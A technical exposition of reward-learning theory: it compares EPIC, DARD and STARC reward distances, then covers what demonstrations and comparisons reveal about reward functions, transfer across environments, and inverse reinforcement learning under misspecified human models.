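To see the effect, change the two-state example so that both actions in X lead to Y. The agent can no longer stay in X. Now raise the reward for staying in X from 0 to 5. No policy ever collects it, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. With all states and actions equally likely, EPIC's canonical forms are:

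| Transition | Reward of 0 for staying in X | Reward of 5 for staying in X |
|---|---|---|
| X to X (impossible) | −0.225 | 3.4 |
| X to Y | 0.225 | −3.4 |
| Y to X | −0.725 | 0.4 |
| Y to Y | 0.725 | −0.4 |

The correlation is about −0.41, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.84. This is larger than the distance between two unrelated functions, which is 0.71. The unused reward affects the other three rows because the averages include it.

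The distance under STARC is 0. The random policy never stays in X, so V(X) is about 3.10 and V(Y) is about 3.45 for both functions. Both therefore have the same canonical form, which is 0 for both actions in X, 0.655 for staying in Y and −0.655 for leaving it.

This depends on computing V with the real dynamics. Skalse and colleagues remark in an appendix that V could come from an entirely different environment, but this is enough only for removing shaping. For example, if V came from the original two-state environment, where the agent can stay in X, it would include the reward of 5 and the two canonical forms would no longer match.

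EPIC can also assign a small distance to opposite reward functions. Suppose both functions give 100 for the impossible stay in X, but one gives 1 for staying in Y and the other gives −1. They rank all policies in opposite orders, so following the wrong one can lose the entire range of 9.5, yet the EPIC distance between them is about 0.008. EPIC's original bound still holds, but the 100 raises it to about 530, far more than any policy could lose. The general proof that EPIC is unsound works the same way. It takes a reward function and its negative, shrinks both, and adds the same redistribution to each, large enough that the shared part outweighs the difference.

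EPIC also doesn't give a lower bound on regret. The proof uses two reward functions, similar to Skalse and Abate's, that reward the same action but swap the values of its two outcomes. With values of 1 and 0.5, the EPIC distance between them is about 0.36, even though they rank policies the same way in every environment. Ng and colleagues' converse allows this because it guarantees only that adding the difference between the two functions would change the best policies for *some* reward function, which may be neither of these. The STARC distance is 0 in every environment because STARC rescales the functions separately for each environment.

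The examples with impossible transitions are evidence against EPIC only if those transitions remain impossible. If the agent could stay in X, two functions that both give a reward of 100 for staying there would lead to nearly the same behaviour, and an EPIC distance of 0.008 would be reasonable.

### Tests in random environments

The comparison of DARD with EPIC in random environments was part of a larger experiment in which Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures. The environments had 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each action could lead to about five states on average. The researchers generated pairs of random reward functions. Because such pairs are nearly always far apart, they also moved from one function to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the first function with the one at each step. This produced the 49,152 pairs.

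The next table shows how well various measures correlated with regret. Except in the last column, each measure uses the same norm for scaling the rewards and for measuring the distance. L1 adds up absolute values, and the weighted version multiplies each value by the probability of its transition, so impossible transitions don't count. The last column gives the lowest correlation for any combination of norms, excluding measures that skip scaling.

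| Treatment of the rewards | L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.598 | −0.048 |
| EPIC's formula | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD's formula | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.095 |
| V terms without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.867 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted form (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

The value-adjusted form beat EPIC's formula in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Its main advantage is reliability, since a poor choice of norms can make the other formulas nearly useless. Without scaling, even the value-adjusted form reached at most 0.171.

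With well-chosen norms, the lead is small. The best result, 0.876, came from a measure outside the STARC family that uses the V terms without averaging over next states, L1 for scaling and weighted L1 for the distance. DARD's formula reached 0.861 with the same norms, slightly above the value-adjusted form with L2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by transition probabilities has much the same effect as removing redistribution.

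The researchers also used a milder kind of regret in the experiment than the one in the theorems. They found the best policy for each function, measured its loss under the other as a share of the range, and averaged the two losses. By this measure, the regret in the penalty example is zero, not 65%. The correlations therefore show how well STARC predicts the result of perfect optimisation in small random environments, not how closely it follows the worst case.

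### Estimating values in large environments

In small environments, a computer can calculate STARC distances exactly, in time that grows as a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Larger environments require an estimate of V, usually from a neural network.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that working out a policy's value is an iterative process that can take about as much computation as some methods of finding the best policy. Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid that computation, so the paper calls relying on value functions "somewhat contradictory" and leaves STARC out of its own work.

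Skalse and colleagues answer that one fixed policy is enough. The agent can act at random throughout, so the tester doesn't have to search for a good policy and risk not finding one. The tester must be able to sample transitions but doesn't need a formula for the dynamics. This is a fair reply to the complaint about principle, since a poor policy does no harm here, but it doesn't settle whether the estimates are accurate enough to use.

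Their own test in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, suggests they may not be. The researchers used the random policy to train a separate value network for each reward function, and measured distances on a scale from 0 to 2. The true reward penalises large actions and distance from the target.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Value expected |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
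| A second, less important target added | 1.26 | Small |
| A random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but 0.90 for two equivalent functions is a serious error. It corresponds to a correlation of only 0.6 between canonical forms that should be identical. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which can only increase a sum of absolute differences, and they note that the estimates can still rank reward functions. But a tester can't use them in a regret bound, because a learned reward that measured 0.9 could be perfect or badly wrong.

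The table of results also leaves out the case where STARC should have the clearest advantage over EPIC. The appendix describes this case, in which a reward equals the true one on every possible transition and is random on impossible ones.

A tester could probably avoid some of this noise by recording one set of long random runs and rescoring them under every reward function, since V depends on the reward function only through the rewards that the fixed policy collects. Shaping would then cancel within each run except for a tiny remainder from the final state, so the first estimate in the table should fall close to 0. This requires a simulator that can start many runs from any state, and the estimates for functions that really differ would still be noisy.

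Continuous environments also pose a problem for the theory, because both proofs rely on the fact that norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, which fails in infinite dimensions. A tester can still calculate something like a STARC distance for a robot arm, but the theorems do not guarantee that it bounds regret. Skalse and colleagues list extensions to continuous spaces and to environments with several agents as future work.

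### One environment and the worst case

A STARC distance applies to one set of dynamics. In the altered two-state example, it is 0 between the reward functions that give 0 and 5 for staying in X, because the agent can't stay there. If the agent later gains that ability, optimizing the second function will lead it to move to X and stay there, and it will get no reward under the first. Under the new dynamics, the STARC distance is 0.84 on EPIC's scale, the same value EPIC gave before the agent could stay in X.

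Skalse and colleagues do not regard this as a meaningful limitation, because a tester can use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be evaluated. That works if the tester knows those dynamics. A tester who can list several plausible environments could compute the distance in each and take the largest. Otherwise, the tester has to choose between a distance like EPIC, which has weaker guarantees that cover every environment, and a STARC distance, which has stronger guarantees for an environment that may be the wrong one.

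One drawback of the worst-case standard is that it counts the loss between any two policies, including pairs that no training algorithm would move between. The penalised reward would be good for an agent that optimises well, but it cannot be equivalent to the original under any distance that meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of completeness. They acknowledge that their definition of regret is "fairly strong" and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

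In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead define the loss separately for each use of a reward function. For planning in a new environment, the loss is the return the chosen policy gives up there. For imitating an expert, it is the gap between the expert's return and the imitator's. For judging how much someone prefers one policy to another, it is the error in the estimated difference between the two policies' returns. They then look for the choice that minimises the loss under the least favourable reward function that fits the data.

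Their small experiment illustrates the last of these uses. A simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has only six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. It must estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true value is 0.39, but reward functions consistent with the feedback imply values from −0.62 to 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limits the error to 0.82, while picking one of the consistent functions arbitrarily could double that limit.

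The result is in units of return for the decision at hand, so there are no unknown constants to interpret. But someone has to specify the use in advance, and the answer may not carry over to another use. When the use is still unknown, Lazzati and Metelli allow the learner to aim for the reward function itself and measure the loss by a distance between reward functions. Their example is L2, which would count harmless shaping as an error. A STARC distance would avoid this if the environment were known.

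## How much of a reward function can data reveal?

Alice's six pieces of feedback were consistent with reward functions that ranked the same two policies differently. More feedback would rule out some of these functions, but for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount leaves several that fit. Researchers call this partial identifiability. This ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining functions lead to the same decision, so we need to know which decisions each kind of data can settle.

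### Data sources and applications

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse and colleagues) treats a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. For demonstrations, f(R) is the policy that the demonstrator follows. For comparisons, f(R) is the probability of each answer to each question. A learner with unlimited data knows f(R) exactly, but can't distinguish R from any other reward function that gives the same f(R).

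An application is a function g that turns R into whatever the user needs, such as the best policy in some environment. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In the two-state example, an optimal agent goes to Y and stays there whether or not leaving Y carries a penalty of 5. A user who wants the best policy can therefore use either reward function, but one who wants to rank all policies needs to know whether the penalty applies, because it changes the ranking.

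The same condition orders data sources by ambiguity. Source A is no more ambiguous than source B if any two reward functions that look the same under A also look the same under B. Processing data therefore never removes ambiguity. For instance, next-state redistribution does not change the expected return of any action, so an algorithm that begins by estimating those returns can't determine how reward is divided among next states, whatever it does afterwards.

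Some pairs of data sources can't be ranked by how much they reveal about a reward function, because each reveals something the other doesn't. Any shaping changes the expected returns of actions, but redistribution does not. Redistribution does change the exact returns of trajectories, but some shaping leaves them the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone.

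### Demonstrations

What a demonstration reveals depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator's policy is optimal, but many algorithms assume one of two kinds of imperfect demonstrator.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)). Here A(s, a) is the action's advantage if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. In the two-state example, going to Y is worth 0.9 more than waiting in X, and staying in Y is worth 1.9 more than leaving. With β = 1, the demonstrator goes to Y 71% of the time when in X and stays 87% of the time when in Y.

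A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to 1/β times the entropy of its action probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread). Its action probabilities also follow an exponential rule, but the value of each action includes future bonuses and accounts for the demonstrator's later randomness. With β = 1, this demonstrator goes to Y 67% of the time and stays there 84% of the time.

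Although the two models predict different behaviour, they leave the same things undetermined, namely potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the MCE case when rewards depend only on the state and action. If π(a|s) is the observed probability of each action, the reward functions that fit are exactly

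r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over next states),

where v can be any function of states. Each choice of v gives one reward function, and v turns out to be the value that an MCE agent would assign to each state. Setting v to zero everywhere makes the logarithms of the probabilities themselves a valid answer. In the two-state example they are −0.41 for going to Y, −1.09 for staying in X, −0.17 for staying in Y and −1.86 for leaving. An MCE agent with these rewards behaves exactly like one that earns 1 for staying in Y and nothing else.

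The policy determines |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, exactly as many as can affect the ranking of policies. An imperfect demonstrator of either kind therefore reveals the whole ranking, while a perfect one reveals only which policies are best. The extra information comes from the mistakes. If a demonstrator errs less often in Y than in X, we can infer that errors in Y lose more reward, but an optimal demonstrator never errs in either state. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment, except one with one state and two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently. Optimal behaviour can still determine the ranking in special cases, such as when every action is optimal in every state and all policies must therefore tie.

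These results assume that the learner knows the policy in every state. Real demonstrations are trajectories, and an optimal demonstrator may never visit some states. The best policy for the robot vacuum cleaner alternates between cleaning and docking, so its battery never goes flat. The demonstrations show only that the reward for a flat battery is too low to make cleaning on a low battery worthwhile. With the other rewards held fixed, a reward of −1,000 for every step spent flat would fit them as well as a reward of about 0.35. A learner that sees only competent behaviour therefore learns little about how bad the avoided outcomes are.

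### What each source leaves open

The table gives the results for unlimited data, all from the environment where the policy will be used. A clip is any part of a trajectory. "Equal shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state. Unreachable transitions are those the agent can never get to from a starting state.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Fixes the best policy? | Fixes the ranking? |
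|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Yes | Only in special cases |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
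| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Equal shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Depends on the environment, but always includes positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least equal shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions; the full list is unknown | Not always | Not always |
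| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Equal shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |

The row for optimal policies assumes that the demonstrator takes each action that is tied for best at least some of the time. Without that assumption, the all-zero reward function would fit any behavior.

### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one, and then the episode ends. The safe action earns 1. The risky action earns 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it averages 1.5 and is the better choice. If heads earned only 1.5, the risky action would average 0.75 and the safe action would be better.

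A person who always picks the better of two outcomes prefers heads to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to tails in both cases, so the learner cannot work out which action to take, however many of these comparisons it sees. This problem disappears if the environment has no randomness, because each action sequence then leads to one trajectory and the learner only has to find the highest-ranked one.

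A person who makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model gives more away. With β = 1, this person prefers heads to the safe outcome 88% of the time if heads is worth 3, but only 62% of the time if it is worth 1.5. In general, if P is the probability of preferring the second trajectory to the first, the difference between their returns is

G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

The error rate therefore measures the strength of the preference, which a consistent person's answers never show.

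This advantage depends on having enough answers to estimate the error rate. If two returns differ by 9 and β is 1, a person picks the worse one about once in 8,100 comparisons. A learner with a few hundred answers about that pair would most likely see no errors and couldn't tell a gap of 9 from one of 90. The advantage also depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a preference.

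The table's result for clips also requires an odd kind of question, because the proof recovers a transition's reward by comparing the transition with an empty clip, in which nothing happens. If a researcher shows people only clips of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes both returns by the same amount, so the answers stay the same. Adding such a constant reversed the order of the vacuum cleaner's two policies when a flat battery ended the episode, and the designer could not have discovered this from comparisons of equal-length clips.

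Choices between lotteries can measure how strong a preference is without relying on mistakes. The learner can ask whether someone prefers the safe outcome or a chance p of heads, and vary p until the person is indifferent. This happens at p = 1/3 if heads is worth 3, and at p = 2/3 if it is worth 1.5. The method applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, which shows that consistent choices between lotteries determine a utility function up to a positive scale and an added constant. In an MDP, these two changes to the returns correspond to positive scaling and equal shaping of the reward.

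### Using the reward in another environment

Most of the positive results in the table no longer hold when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on redistribution shows that a reward function learned from data that don't reveal redistribution can have any average reward for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment. They conclude that such data cannot guarantee anything about behaviour in the new environment if enough of its transitions differ.

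The proof solves two equations for each state and action. With a coin that is fair during training and lands heads 90% of the time at deployment, the rewards h for heads and t for tails must satisfy

½h + ½t = 1 and 0.9h + 0.1t = −100.

The solution is h = −125.25 and t = 127.25. A solution always exists when there are two different sets of probabilities, because neither can be a multiple of the other.

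Demonstrations of all three kinds have this problem, because reward functions that differ only by redistribution can produce the same demonstrations. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance to show that, for any policy the learner observes, some of the reward functions that fit it are as far apart in the new environment as two reward functions can be. This holds even if the dynamics differ only slightly and at only one state and action. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes.

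Small changes do damage only if the rewards are huge, so this is usually less of a problem than it sounds. If the deployed coin lands heads 51% of the time, an average of −100 requires rewards of −5,049 and 5,051. If rewards are known to be no larger than 10 in size, the average must be between 0.82 and 1.18. The theorem allows rewards of any size, but practical algorithms usually restrict them.

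The theorem doesn't apply to comparisons, because a person who sees the coin land judges heads and tails separately, so their answers show any redistribution of reward between the two. Noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward for every transition that can happen in the training environment, but they give no information about transitions that only become possible later.

The theorem also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Skalse and Abate point out that this restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it. Even then, demonstrations in one environment don't determine what happens in others, because no single form of shaping then works in every environment.

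For example, suppose the two-state agent has two buttons, "stay" and "switch", and its reward depends only on its current state and the button it presses. The original function gives 1 for pressing "stay" in Y. The shaped function gives 9 for pressing "switch" in X and −10 for pressing it in Y. Both lead to the same behaviour. But if someone swaps what the buttons do, so that "switch" leaves the agent where it is, the shaped function makes it best to remain in X and press "switch" forever, which earns nothing under the original. If the shaped reward had depended on the next state, it would have given 9 for arriving in Y by either button, and the agent would have behaved correctly.

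### Learning from several environments

Which changes to the reward function stay hidden depends on the environment, so observing the same person in a second environment can reveal them. Combining different kinds of data from one environment usually helps less, because most kinds leave similar changes hidden.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner designs the tasks. The paper assumes that the person's reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, and that one reference state has a reward of 0. In each task, the person can stay in the current state or move permanently to the reference state. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and checks whether the person stays. If the person stays with a penalty of 0.5 but leaves with a penalty of 0.75, the state's original reward must be between 0.5 and 0.75. Each task halves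 the range for every state at once, so ten tasks determine all the rewards to within 0.001. Like the probability in a lottery, the known bonus or penalty gives the learner a scale for measuring the person's preference.

Few real situations give a learner that much control. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, where the person demonstrates the right policy only if the learner's attempt loses more than ε. For a reward function with d unknown numbers, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes. The algorithm may never identify the reward function, since the same task could come up every time, but then the learner can repeat what it has seen.

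Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough for MCE demonstrators. Each environment gives a version of their formula with its own unknown v. Both versions must produce the same reward, which gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

Two discount factors can also be enough. The original and shaped functions in the two-state example produce the same behaviour when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, going from X to Y is worth 0.5 more than waiting under the original function and 4.5 more under the shaped one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would then go to Y 62% of the time under the original function and 99% of the time under the shaped one. A researcher probably can't change a person's discount factor, though, so the result is more useful for comparing two people who want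 the same thing but differ in patience.

A deadline has a similar effect. Kim and co-workers showed in 2021 that it can make the rewards of MCE agents identifiable in environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal the immediate rewards of the actions available in each state. One step earlier, its choices also reflect where those actions lead, which lets the learner compare rewards between states. In the two-state example, two steps are enough. This works only if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth.

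### How different the environments must be

These results assume that the learner knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the results can fail when the learner's estimates of the policies are slightly wrong. In their example, there are two states, and the expert prefers to be in one of them. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes, so it acts at random. In the second, one action has a very slight effect. The two environments satisfy the condition for identifying the reward, but the negative of the true reward fits the expert's behavior in both almost perfectly. An agent trained on this negated reward in a third environment, where actions matter, tries to leave the state that the expert prefers.

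Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ by using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions. For rewards that depend on the state and action, the changes that an environment hides form such a space. Every environment hides the addition of a constant, so the smallest angle between two of these spaces is always zero. The next smallest, θ, shows how well the pair of environments exposes everything else. If each expert's policy is within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment the loss is at most

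ε / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the environments and on how randomly the experts act.

In the two-button example, θ between the original wiring and the swapped wiring is about 84°, close to the maximum of 90°. If the second environment instead has a "switch" button that fails 1% of the time, θ is about 0.03°, which makes 1/sin²(θ/2) about seven million times larger. Adding a nearly identical environment therefore helps little, even though it satisfies the condition for exact identification.

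The bound is of little use for estimating how much data a learner needs in practice. For MCE experts with two actions, β = 1, rewards of up to 1 in size and γ = 0.9, the product of just two of its factors is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. Their experiments do support the role of the angle θ. They learned rewards from two experts in a grid world, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased θ, and the learned reward then worked better in two test settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

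With a single expert, the loss is provably small if the rewards are bounded and the new environment is similar enough to the old one. This fits the coin example, where a limit on the size of the rewards kept a small change in the dynamics from doing much harm.

### Choosing where to watch

The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), studies how to choose the environments in which to request demonstrations. In its setting, a learner has a fixed list of environments and can ask an MCE expert to demonstrate in any of them. The learner first goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

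After this warm-up, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. In an unlisted environment, there may be a further loss from parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce that loss, but adding a suitable environment to the list can.

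The team tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had ten environments to choose from and saw 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, averaged over 20 runs. In one set, the ten environments differed from one another by similar amounts, while in the other, some were much alike and others very different.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
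|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Expert's actions copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Choosing actively made a large difference only when the environments differed unevenly, which is when some demonstrations are mostly redundant. The learner also did slightly better without the warm-up that the proof requires.

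The last two rows pose the biggest problem for inverse reinforcement learning, whose main advantage over copying the expert is supposed to be that a reward function carries over to new environments. In these results, a reward function learned in one environment did worse in new ones than a direct copy of the expert's actions. Learned reward functions did better than copying only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

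In a second test, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with rewards at three goals. With active choice and no warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An MCE expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are worth the same to it. Villin and colleagues used simulated experts that followed the model exactly, with a β that the learner knew. A real person who couldn't reach a goal might search for a gap in the wall or give up and stand still, and the learner would take either as evidence about which squares the person likes.

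## What if the model of human behaviour is wrong?

Villin and colleagues simulated experts who behaved exactly as the learner assumed, but real people don't. A behavioural model is misspecified if it differs from the process that produced the data. The learner then finds a reward function that would explain the behaviour if the model were right, and a reward distance can measure how far this function may be from the true one. If the true reward could be any function, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can leave the learned reward far from it. The distance is much smaller if the learner can rule out huge rewards and arbitrary shaping.

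### Measuring the error

Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the process that really produces the behaviour. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R\*).

In their 2023 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate gave a yes-or-no answer. They sorted reward functions into equivalence classes, such as those with the same policy ordering, and counted f as robust to g only if R_h is always in the same class as R\*. This test treats all errors alike. In the two-state example, where the true reward is 1 for staying in Y, a learner that also gives 0.001 for staying in X fails, and so does a learner that gets every preference backwards.

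*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the size of the error, but it uses the squared L2 distance between the parameters of the two reward functions and assumes that only one reward function fits the data best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that assumption and use a STARC distance, d, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. If θ is the angle between two standardised reward functions, d is sin(θ/2). As with EPIC, unrelated reward functions are at distance 0.71 and opposite ones at 1. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

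- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- f and g are different.

The first condition limits the error when the data come from g. The second requires the model to work when it is correct, which excludes models that succeed only because g never produces the behaviour on which they fail. The third ensures that the data never contain behaviour that is impossible under the learner's model.

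A model that assumes optimal behaviour fails the second condition for small ε in almost every environment, because optimal behaviour doesn't always reveal the policy ordering.

### Harmless errors

Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) models meet the second condition, even with ε = 0. For these models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that moves every reward function by at most ε. Robustness therefore requires the person to behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different preferences.

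A wrong temperature parameter causes no error in this test. If a Boltzmann-rational person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large, apart from shaping and redistribution. Scaling does not affect the policy ordering, so the distance is 0. The same is true of MCE models.

The mistake has to be the same in every state, though. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, waiting in X lowers the return by 0.9 and leaving Y lowers it by 1.9, compared with the best action. If the person has β = 2 in X but β = 1 in Y, a learner that assumes β = 1 in both infers reductions of 1.8 and 1.9. The reward function it learns is a distance of about 0.29 from the true one.

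### Nearly identical behaviour, opposite preferences

Even a nearly perfect model's predictions differ slightly from what people do, and a learner with limited data can only estimate a policy approximately. Ideally, small changes in the observed policy would therefore cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model guarantees this when all reward functions are possible. A model is continuous if small enough changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models.

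To see why, suppose one person gets a reward of 0.001 for staying in Y and another gets −0.001. Both care so little that they act almost at random. With β = 1, the first stays in Y 50.05% of the time and the second 49.98% of the time, so it would take millions of observations to reliably tell them apart. But they rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between their reward functions is 1.

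Excluding very small reward functions doesn't fix this, because adding the same large shaping term to both functions makes the rewards large without changing either person's behaviour. The learner would instead have to set a lower limit on the size of the canonical form, which shaping doesn't affect. It would also need an upper limit, because people with very strong preferences hardly ever make the mistakes that reveal the rest of the ranking. With both limits, reward functions that are far apart always produce measurably different Boltzmann-rational policies, although the difference may be small.

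Hong and colleagues found a different kind of instability, in environments with continuous actions. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer from a single choice, 0.8, whether they like high or low numbers. The natural answer is high. But people who like low numbers might have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around 0.8. The interval can be so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the policy as a whole, yet it makes a choice of 0.8 evidence that the person likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to match the data exactly.

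### A slightly wrong discount factor

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person in the two-state example discounts with γ₂ = 0.901, but the learner assumes γ₁ = 0.9. If the learner knows β, it can infer from the person's behaviour that waiting in X is worse than the best move there by 0.901, and leaving Y by 1.901. One reward function that fits gives −0.901 for waiting in X, −1.901 for leaving Y and 0 for the other two moves. It fits under any discount factor, because the best moves always earn 0, so the future adds nothing to the value of any move. Under the person's own discount factor, it ranks all policies correctly.

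Under the learner's model, however, adding any shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) gives another function that fits equally well. To see its effect under the person's discount factor, we can split the term in two:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping under γ₂, so it is harmless. The rest is a real reward or penalty for arriving in s′. If Φ(X) is 0, it is a penalty of 0.001 × Φ(Y) for every step that ends in Y.

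| Φ(Y) | Penalty for each step ending in Y | Distance from the true reward | Best move in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Go to Y |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | Go to Y |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Go to Y |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.49 | Stay in X |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.94 | Stay in X |

Once Φ(Y) passes about 901, an agent trained on the learned reward with the correct discount factor never goes to Y and gets no reward.

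The usual models of behaviour make the same predictions after potential shaping of the reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that for all such models, any error in the discount factor rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes, whichever discount factor is used to compare the reward functions.

The figure of 0.5 comes from the case where someone uses the learned reward with a discount factor different from the person's. Some reward function R† then affects the ranking of policies under the new discount factor but not the person's behaviour. R† and −R† produce the same data and are 1 apart, so by the triangle inequality any reward function the learner chooses is at least 0.5 from one of them.

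Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, but orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart on their scale. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. If the occupancy measures formed a disc, the worst loss at this angle would still be 87% of the gap between the best and worst policies. The learner can limit the distance to 0.5 only by choosing a reward function that gives all policies the same return. Any other choice is at least 0.71 from at least one of R† and −R†.

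The same threshold applies to errors in the dynamics, except that next-state redistribution replaces shaping, as in the earlier coin example. The person's beliefs about the dynamics can cause the same problem. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate their control over random events and underestimate the effects of inertia on moving objects.

### Ruling out extreme reward functions

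These theorems concern the worst reward function that fits, but the first row of the table shows that another function that fits may have no error. The learner can avoid the problem by choosing that function if the learned reward will be used in the person's own environment with the person's own discount factor. However, that function penalises particular actions regardless of where they lead, so it may fail in a new environment, as the shaped reward does in the two-button example.

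Limiting the size of the rewards also helps. The bad functions in the table give a reward of about −1,000 or less for leaving Y, while the true rewards are no larger than 1. If the learner rejects any function with a reward above 10 in absolute value, the distance in this example stays below 0.003.

Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions for this reason. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for staying in Y and 0 for staying in X, and the learner knows that only staying put can earn a reward. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the person's is 0.901, it infers rewards of 1.0005 and −0.0005. Even if the person's discount factor is 0.8, it infers 0.95 and 0.05. A small error in the model now causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But the restriction has to be true, and Skalse and Abate warn that this is hard to ensure.

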